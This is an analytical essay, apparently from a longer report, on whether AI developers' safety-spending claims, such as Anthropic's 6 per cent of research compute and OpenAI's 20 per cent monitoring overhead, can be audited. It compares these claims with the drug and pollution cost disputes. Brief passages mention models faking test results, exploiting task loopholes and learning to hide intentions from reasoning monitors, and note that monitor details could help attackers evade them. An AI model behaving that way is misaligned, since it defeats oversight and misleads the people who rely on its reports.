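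Anthropic called the figure conservative because it counted as capability work any compute that advanced safety and capability equally. Such compute is a joint cost, and counting it this way lowers the reported safety share. Suppose a company uses 6 units of compute only for safety, 84 only for capability and 10 for experiments that serve both equally. It could report a safety share of 6, 11 or 16 per cent, depending on whether it counts none, half or all of the shared work. Anthropic chose the strictest of these rules, but it also decided which experiments served both purposes equally.

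A single week is a small sample. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the dates as 13 to 20 July. A large training run or safety experiment that week would have changed the safety share, even if the annual budget stayed the same.

Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. Mint and The Indian Express describe it as the share of research by AI systems that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that went to research by AI systems, which would not measure safety work. The 6 per cent figure does not depend on which description is right.

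Reporters also changed what the percentages were a share of. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 per cent of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". But the 6 per cent was a share of research compute only, and it covered safety work in general. Anthropic also uses a great deal of compute to serve customers. If research took 40 per cent of all compute, 6 per cent of research compute would be 2.4 per cent of the total.

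For the same reason, Anthropic's 6 per cent and OpenAI's 20 per cent do not show that OpenAI spends more on safety. One developer could truthfully report both figures. Suppose it uses 400 units of compute for research. Of these, 24 go to safety experiments, 200 to inference that it monitors, and 40 to the monitoring itself. Its safety experiments use 6 per cent of its research compute, and its monitoring uses 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers.

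### Anthropic's prospectus

In 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, so it had to give investors a prospectus with its accounts. Reporters saw a draft in September. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that Anthropic said the returns on its safety research spending were unclear and did not disclose the amount. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* also reported that Anthropic gave no figure, though it called the work "resource-intensive".

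Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October. The Indian Express reported the company's revenue, losses and compute costs in detail, but gave no total for safety spending. A reporter could have missed a number in such a long document, though a dollar figure for Anthropic's safety spending would have been news.

The accounts do show how much Anthropic spends on compute. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that compute made up $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports on an amendment of 2 November, which shows that compute and infrastructure made up $18.8 billion of the $34.5 billion in operating expenses for the first nine months of 2026.

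These totals put a loose limit on the dollar value of the 6 per cent. If Anthropic had used all $18.8 billion of compute for research, and the July week was typical, safety would have accounted for about $1.1 billion over nine months. If only a third had gone to research, the figure would have been about $380 million. Neither figure includes salaries, which are part of the other $15.7 billion of expenses.

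An accountant with full access to Anthropic's accounts could not simply look up the cost of safety compute. CNN Chile reports that the company manages chips from different suppliers as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive. No chips are set aside for safety research, so Anthropic has to work out the safety share from records of how teams used the pool.

The developer then has to choose a price for computing capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. Suppose chips cost $2 an hour under long contracts and $5 at short notice. A safety experiment that takes a million chip-hours would cost $2 million at the long-contract price and $5 million at the short-notice price. If Anthropic would have rented a million fewer short-notice hours without the experiment,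 the incremental cost is $5 million, whichever chips the experiment ran on.

Delays also cost money that the accounts do not record as safety spending. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic put off the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. If the model goes on sale a month late as a result, the company loses revenue, but it has not paid anyone for safety. Better protection also serves both safety and commercial purposes, because it keeps the model away from criminals who could misuse it and from competitors.

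A company selling shares may have reason to make its safety costs look small, because investors could see them as money that earns no return. One commentator, who writes as thezvi, read the public prospectus closely and thought from its tone that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Anthropic did warn investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled staff, and it gave about 80 of the draft's 261 pages to risks.

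The sale went ahead without any public dispute over a total for safety spending. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, and that the SEC had declared its registration effective. That declaration allows a company to sell its shares, but it does not mean the SEC has found the company's claims to be accurate.

### Estimates of safety staff

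Counting employees avoids some of the problems with compute, but someone must decide who works on safety. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made a "rough estimate" from AI companies' staffing. She wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error compared with spending on more powerful systems.

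A transatlantic airliner can carry about 150 to 400 people, so the comparison gives only a rough scale. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If 300 people worked on safety across the whole industry, that would equal less than 6 per cent of Anthropic's headcount.

The number of safety staff depends heavily on which jobs count. An engineer who builds the monitoring system for OpenAI's agents may have the title "security engineer" or "infrastructure engineer", so a count of people with "safety" or "alignment" in their titles would miss them. A count that included everyone who tests models for dangerous behaviour would be much larger, but some of those people also test whether the models are good enough to sell.

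Reorganisations can change the count of safety researchers without changing their work. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members when the company disbanded it and moved them to other teams. A count based on team names would have fallen by about 25, even if all of them had kept working on the same problem. Some may have stopped, but only they or their managers could say how many.

Headcounts also become a worse measure of the scale of research as AI systems do more of it. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A safety team of 50 people with thousands of agents may do more work than a team of 200 without agents.

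### The forecast cost of the EU's AI Act

AI developers and their critics also argue about what safety rules will cost. The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, placed its most demanding requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A study for the Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated that these requirements could add about €29,000, or 17 per cent, to the cost of a system worth €170,000.

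The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the proposal, used the study to predict a far larger burden. It said in July 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent.

The researchers behind the study objected that the Center had applied the 17 per cent to all spending on AI, although the requirements covered only high-risk systems, which they expected to be 5 to 15 per cent of the total. They also said that 17 per cent was the maximum, for a company that was not already doing any of the required work. Many companies test their software and keep records voluntarily, so their added cost would be lower.

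The objection about scope greatly affects the estimate. If high-risk systems accounted for 5 to 15 per cent of spending, the Center's own method would give about €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion instead of €31 billion. If companies already did half of the required work, the cost would be half that. The Center could argue that officials would interpret "high-risk" broadly, but the total would reach €31 billion only if officials treated nearly all AI as high-risk and companies did none of the required work already.

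The Center also warned that a small business with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Most of that was for setting up a quality management system (the procedures a company uses to check its own work), which the study estimated would cost up to €330,000. A medical device manufacturer would normally have such a system already, but a software start-up might not. The €400,000 could therefore be a fair upper estimate for the start-up but a poor guide to what a typical company would pay.

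Companies do not yet have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, so nobody can compare these forecasts with the actual cost of full compliance. Some companies have started to prepare, but their spending so far may include work on requirements that lawmakers later drop or change. The final Act also added duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that were not in the 2021 proposal the study costed. Any later comparison will have to leave out the cost of those duties.

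## Which checks would work on AI safety spending

Nobody can yet compare the AI Act forecasts with real costs, but other checks could start sooner because AI developers are already spending money on safety. In the older disputes, a check worked when someone had recorded the cost separately and both sides could agree on what to count. Some of the AI developers' spending meets those conditions. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated what several developers spend, but it does not compare their costs with those of drug companies or polluters. The judgements below about which checks would transfer are therefore inferences from the older cases.

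### Confidential surveys

The Tufts surveys depended on drug companies tracking trial costs by project, and on having enough companies that a published average wouldn't reveal any one company's figures. AI developers probably have the records, because the software that assigns jobs to chips normally logs each job. But there are too few developers for an average to conceal their individual figures. Suppose three developers tell a researcher that they use 5, 6 and 13 per cent of their research compute for safety, and the researcher publishes only the average, 8 per cent. If the first has already published its figure, the second can work out the third's by subtraction.

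The companies that answer may also differ from those that don't. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded nine developers and sent each a questionnaire. The five that replied, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, received the five highest grades. Replying was one of the index's 37 indicators, so it raised a company's grade slightly, and it also gave the graders more evidence. Even so, a spending survey with the same five respondents would probably overstate what the industry as a whole spends on safety.

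None of the 37 indicators measures spending. The institute could add a question about it, but would first need to find out whether companies understand the question in the same way. Otherwise, the answers would mainly reflect each company's own definition of safety. A trial of the Census Bureau's pollution questionnaire at 18 plants compared the answers with independent cost estimates. There are so few AI developers that a researcher could run such a trial at all of them, if they agreed.

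### Outside estimates of company spending

Reconstructions of drug costs were most reliable for companies with a single product. A large AI developer's budget covers many purposes besides safety.

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from figures reported by the news site The Information. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion, which implied expenses of $9.7 billion. It had spent $4.1 billion on training models. Its gross margin was 40 per cent, so serving customers must have cost 60 per cent of revenue, or $2.7 billion. That left $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch AI called the estimates "somewhat speculative".

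Anthropic's prospectus later made it possible to test Epoch AI's estimates. The estimate for compute, $6.8 billion, was about 7 per cent below the $7.33 billion in the accounts, which is close for a calculation based on press reports. The estimate for all expenses was 23 per cent too low. Part of that gap may come from different definitions, because Epoch AI worked from a loss figure that excluded depreciation and some other costs.

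The prospectus can also be used to estimate the dollar value of the 6 per cent of research compute that Anthropic says went to safety. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free access to its Claude models. That leaves $5.9 billion to $6.6 billion for training, research and internal use, and 6 per cent of that is roughly $360 million to $390 million.

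This range is much narrower than the total for compute alone allows, but it rests on some generous assumptions. The 6 per cent came from a single week in July, after the period the accounts cover. Some internal use of Claude may not count as research, which would lower the result. The figure also leaves out salaries and any safety checks on customers' conversations, which Anthropic may record as a cost of serving customers.

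Other estimates start from electricity. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent chance that the true number lies between 1.25 million and 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gave 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the estimate from the cloud bill was about a third higher than the one from electricity.

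The evidence on Anthropic's chips is weaker, because the main source is a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors. OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own, although Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have used cheaper chips or added much of its capacity late in the year. It treats the memo as possibly biased and allows for a larger error.

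Google and Meta are harder still to check, because their AI laboratories share chips with other parts of the business. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers as well as business users of Google's own Gemini models. The rest is split between Google DeepMind and internal uses such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total. Any figure for safety's share of DeepMind's compute would therefore depend on that guess.

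Suppliers' records offer a way to check payments without relying on the developer. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX prospectus in which the company said Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. Such figures go out of date quickly. By October, Tom's Hardware was reporting payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered the full capacity.

Even outsiders with leaked documents can disagree widely. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, from the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, reported that OpenAI spent $5.02 billion on running its models in the first half of 2025, while earlier press reports had put its "cost of revenue" at $2.5 billion. Both figures could be right if OpenAI, like Anthropic, counted only paying customers in its cost of revenue and recorded the cost of free users elsewhere. The newsletter assumed that the two figures measured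 the same thing.

None of these estimates can isolate safety work. A chip draws about the same power whether it is training a model to write code or testing whether the model deceives people, and the cloud provider charges the same for both. A researcher also can't find the safety share by subtracting everything else from the total, because the uncertainty in the total could be larger than that share. If OpenAI devoted 6 per cent of its chips to safety, that would be the equivalent of about 104,000 H100s, but the lower end of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's total is 490,000 below its central estimate.

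Even detailed accounts may not show safety spending. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed finances when they sold shares in January 2026, so Epoch AI could separate their staff costs from their compute costs. Z.ai's expenses in the first half of 2025 were $312 million, including $183 million for research compute and $72 million for staff. The breakdown has no category for safety.

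### What the new legal powers reach

In the Merck case, the government's auditors failed to get research records because the law's wording did not cover them. The Senate got much further with Gilead, but never defined the cost it wanted. To settle a dispute about AI safety spending, a legal power would need to name the records it covers and define the cost.

The European Commission comes closest to being able to check AI safety spending. Since August 2026, the AI Act has let it demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, for a false or missing answer. It can request only what it needs to judge whether the company is complying. The Act requires developers to document the compute they used to train a model, but not what they spent on safety.

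A code of practice for the Act gives the Commission a better reason to ask. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise that their boards or senior managers will oversee whether staff responsible for severe risks get adequate people, money and compute. The Commission could reasonably ask a signatory to show how much of each it gave those staff. It would have to protect business secrets in the answer, so the public might learn only whether the Commission was satisfied. Medicare's price negotiations have the same limitation.

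In the United States, Illinois has an audit law and California has a register of AI auditors, but neither necessarily means that anyone checks spending. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its safety plan has to look at the budget only if the developer promised one in the plan. A register can help a developer find a qualified auditor, but the auditor still needs permission to see the developer's records.

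The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. According to press reports, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies could ask that auditor to check a safety spending figure, but the reported terms do not require this.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer, may be more useful. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept them. An evaluator who already examines a company's models and safeguards could check which training runs the company monitors, and would need only the job logs to measure the compute. Access to those logs depends on terms that the companies control.

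Anthropic's legal form could also provide a check. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law requires such a company to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The company chooses the standards it reports against, so shareholders could press for safety spending to be one of them.

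A government that buys AI services could also make access to safety records a condition of the contract. Merck accepted that Congress could impose this kind of condition. It would work best on developers that badly want the contract, and wouldn't affect those that don't sell to governments.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Researchers could test environmental forecasts when they had a clear unit and someone later measured the cost in the same unit. OpenAI's estimate of 20 per cent for monitoring meets the first condition, because the company said what it is a percentage of. The company also promised to publish more about the system. If it later reports the measured overhead, outsiders can compare that figure with the estimate.

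Checks on AI safety spending would have to allow for changes in the mix of work. Suppose monitoring adds 10 per cent to the compute for ordinary coding tests and 60 per cent for hacking tests. A developer that uses 400 units of compute on coding tests and 100 on hacking tests will need another 100 units for monitoring, an average of 20 per cent. If it switches to 250 units of each, the average will rise to 35 per cent, although the monitoring system is the same. Separate figures for each type of work would keep a change in the mix from being mistaken for a change in the monitoring.

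A fall in the cost could also mean that the developer was monitoring less, just as some steel companies saved money on coke ovens by not fully complying with regulations. OpenAI is automating simulated attacks on the barriers around its research systems. If it tested its monitors in a similar way, it could publish the monitors' cost alongside the share of attacks they caught, and readers could see whether a fall in cost came with weaker monitoring.

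The studies of pollution rules often appeared ten years or more after the forecasts. AI developers can compare their forecasts with actual figures much sooner, since they can measure compute as they use it. They would also need to, because both the models and the safety measures may have changed within a year.

### Market prices and engineering estimates

The price of a sulphur dioxide allowance showed how much it cost to cut pollution, because every allowance was the same and monitors measured each plant's emissions. Companies have no comparable unit of AI safety to trade. But they do rent chips, so a known amount of safety compute can be priced at rental rates.

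Those prices change a lot. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Prices then rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. A developer that rented at market prices and kept its safety budget the same in dollars through that rise would have bought 23 per cent less computing. A claim in dollars should therefore include the number of chip-hours.

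Developers may also want to count the sales they gave up. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's customers wanted more compute than it could supply. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve paying customers, so it earned almost $7 for each dollar of that compute. It could therefore describe safety experiments that used $1 million of compute as costing $1 million or nearly $7 million in lost sales. Like the cost of capital in drug research, the lost sales can be real. But the larger figure assumes that the next customer would have paid as much as the average one and that Anthropic would have used the chips for sales instead of more research.

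Some safety services have an ordinary price. When a developer pays an outside company to test a model, or rewards hackers for reporting flaws, the invoices show the cost. Those invoices would settle that part of a spending claim, though it is probably not the largest part.

Engineering estimates are more promising for monitoring. A teardown is unusually easy with software, because an engineer can run the same model on the same tasks with the monitoring on and then off. Suppose the model needs 100 chip-hours without monitoring and 104 with detectors that read its internal activity. The detectors flag 2 per cent of sessions, and automated investigators use eight times as much compute to examine each flagged session as the model used to run it. The investigators then add 16 chip-hours, bringing the total overhead to 20 per cent. If the detectors flagged 4 per cent of sessions, the overhead would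 be 36 per cent.

Outsiders can't run this test on OpenAI's unreleased models, but they can build a similar system around a model that anyone can download. That would show whether 20 per cent is plausible and which settings the figure depends on, though not what the engineers or the pause in training cost OpenAI.

### Classification rules and assurance

The EU taxonomy narrowed the argument over green spending by defining both what counts as green and the total it is measured against. AI safety spending has no equivalent definitions. If an accountant were asked today to give assurance on the share of spending a developer attributes to safety, they could check the arithmetic and whether the company had followed its own rules, but they would have no outside standard for judging those rules.

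A workable standard would need at least three categories: work done only for safety, work that also improves the product, and everything else. Anthropic already had to identify the work in the second category to leave it out of its 6 per cent figure. If it published the size of that category, readers could see how much the figure depends on leaving it out. The standard would also have to define the total used to calculate the percentage, for example as all the compute a company used for research over a full year.

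Measuring over a full year matters because safety's share of compute can rise without any increase in safety work. In August 2026, OpenAI said that a significant number of its research jobs remained paused until they met new security standards, and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first. Suppose a company normally uses 10 units of compute for safety and 90 for everything else. If it pauses work that uses 40 of the 90, safety's share rises from 10 per cent to almost 17 per cent. Anyone who measured only that week would think the company had sharply increased its safety work.

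Politics can weaken a good definition, as the EU's dispute over gas and its later exemptions show. AI developers would have similar reasons to lobby over what counts as safety, and they know far more about the work than the officials who would write the standard.

### An audit of OpenAI's 20 per cent

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute in all, including monitoring, and monitoring adds 20 per cent to the compute used by the work it covers. If it covers 100 units of work, it uses 20 units, or 2 per cent of the total. If it covers 500 units, it uses 100, or 10 per cent. Its share can't exceed a sixth, because even if the developer only ran monitored models, monitoring would use 20 of every 120 units and inference the other 100.

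eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described the cost as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster", which is too high even in that extreme case. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* overlooked the limit to work with tools and wrote that the system covers everything OpenAI runs on its Astra model. An estimate based on that wording would be too high if much of Astra's work involves no tools.

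To confirm the company-wide figure, an auditor would need these records:

- invoices and leases from OpenAI's suppliers, which show how much computing capacity it had;
- logs of every job, with the team, the model, the type of chip and the hours it ran;
- the list of models that require monitoring, and the date when the requirement began for each;
- records of which jobs gave the model tools;
- for training runs, a split between the compute that generated the model's answers and the compute that updated the model, because the 20 per cent applies only to inference;
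- the chip-hours that the detectors and automated investigators used;
- the same figures from before August 2026, when OpenAI already monitored some of its riskiest work.

The auditor would first check that the logged jobs add up to the capacity on the invoices, after allowing for idle chips. If the invoices show 1,000 units and logged jobs and idle chips account for only 850, the missing 150 could change the result. The auditor would then pick jobs at random and check that OpenAI had classified them correctly. This could also uncover jobs that should have had monitoring and didn't, which would matter more to the public than the percentage.

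The detectors would probably be the hardest part to measure, because they may share the model's chips and never appear in the logs as separate jobs. The auditor could ask OpenAI to repeat a sample of tasks inside a secure system with the detectors off, and compare the chip-hours.

An auditor could use these records to confirm how much compute the monitoring used. They could then use the older logs to work out how much of that compute was new, although OpenAI might have expanded its monitoring anyway to protect its own systems. The cost in dollars would still depend on which price the auditor used for the chips.

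### Objections to checking safety spending

Much safety work also makes the product better. OpenAI, for example, trains its models not to exploit loopholes in their tasks and to be honest about what they have done. A programming assistant that fakes its test results is both unsafe and hard to sell, so nobody can say what share of that training is for safety. This is a good argument against publishing a single total, but a weaker one against publishing the shared work on its own line, where readers can count all of it or none. If that line were much larger than the others, readers would learn that any single safety percentage depends mostly on how the shared work is counted.

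Categories also change quickly. OpenAI once reserved some monitoring for its riskiest jobs, then within weeks required it for many more. The standard accounting solution is to calculate one period under both the old and new definitions so that readers can see the effect. The Census Bureau's figures for 1999 and 2005 lacked such an overlap and are hard to compare. A developer that keeps its job logs can recalculate old figures fairly easily, while a plant manager would have had to search years of invoices.

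There are too few major AI developers for researchers to use the statistical methods that Morgenstern and colleagues applied to thousands of factory records. Researchers could follow each developer over time, but a change in one company's spending could have many explanations. An auditor, however, could examine every major developer in detail because there are so few.

Commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold totals. Anthropic's prospectus named its main suppliers and described contracts that Tom's Hardware added up to about $800 billion. A company that has published that much would reveal little by adding how much of its compute went to safety. Secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold job logs, which could reveal which experiments a company is running, and details of its detectors, which could help an attacker evade them. An auditor could see those records and publish only the totals.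 The public would have to trust the auditor, as it has to trust Tufts, but an auditor can inspect the records behind a company's answers, while Tufts relied on the answers themselves.

The most serious objection is that spending does not measure safety. A company can waste money on useless tests, while one that finds a cheaper way to monitor its models will appear to care less about safety. The Next Web reports that, in OpenAI's own research, monitoring a model's reasoning did not stop all misbehaviour and could teach the model to hide its intentions. Spending more on such a method could even reduce safety. These are good reasons to grade companies on their practices, as the Future of Life Institute does, and not to rank them by budget.

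But developers have chosen to make claims about spending, and people rely on them. These claims are worth checking even if a true claim is only weak evidence that the models are safe.

### Whether the older lessons carry over

The best reason to think these lessons apply to AI is that disputes over AI spending have already raised the same problems. The arguments over OpenAI's pledge and Shell's renewables division were both about how broad a category was. Reporters presented a share of monitored work as a share of a whole cluster, just as campaigners and companies have quoted a drug's cost without saying what it includes. These problems come from missing definitions and private records, whatever the industry.

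AI developers may even be easier to check, because a computer cluster can record what every chip did and for how long. No regulator in the older disputes had such a detailed record of the activity whose cost it wanted to know.

The strongest objection to the comparison is that the older disputes concerned things people could count. Researchers could divide drug spending by the number of approved drugs, and pollution-control spending by the tons of pollution removed. Safety has no such unit, so nobody can calculate a unit cost or tell from total spending how much safety a company bought. A detailed log doesn't help if people can't agree which jobs count as safety work.

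The older methods are also slow. The Merck case lasted almost nine years, while OpenAI's Superalignment team existed for ten months. OpenAI might have replaced its models, its chips and its definition of safety several times before a court ruled on access to the team's records.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different claims. The older methods should work for a claim about a named activity, such as monitoring, because the developer can measure it and an auditor can repeat the measurement. They will work badly for a claim about everything a company does for safety, because most of the disagreement there is over what counts as safety.

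### The checks compared

| Check | What made it work or fail before | Do AI developers meet the condition? | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential survey | Project records and enough firms to hide each one in an average | Probably for records, no for numbers | Finding out what companies record and how they define safety |
| Reconstruction | Public records that tie spending to one product or purpose | Yes for total compute at some companies, no for safety | Setting an upper limit on safety spending |
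| Legal access | A law that names the records and defines the cost | Not yet; the European Commission's powers come closest | Getting job logs and budgets that companies withhold |
| Comparison with outcomes | A forecast with a clear unit, and a later measurement in the same unit | Yes for OpenAI's monitoring estimate if it publishes results, no for its 2023 pledge | Testing forecasts within months |
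| Market prices | Identical units, measured quantities and stable rules | Only for renting chips and buying outside services | Turning a known amount of compute into money |
| Engineering estimate | Two similar products, one with the safety measure and one without | Yes for monitoring, no for most research | Testing whether a claimed overhead is plausible |
| Classification rules with assurance | An outside definition of both the category and the total | No; each company uses its own | Making figures comparable between companies and years |
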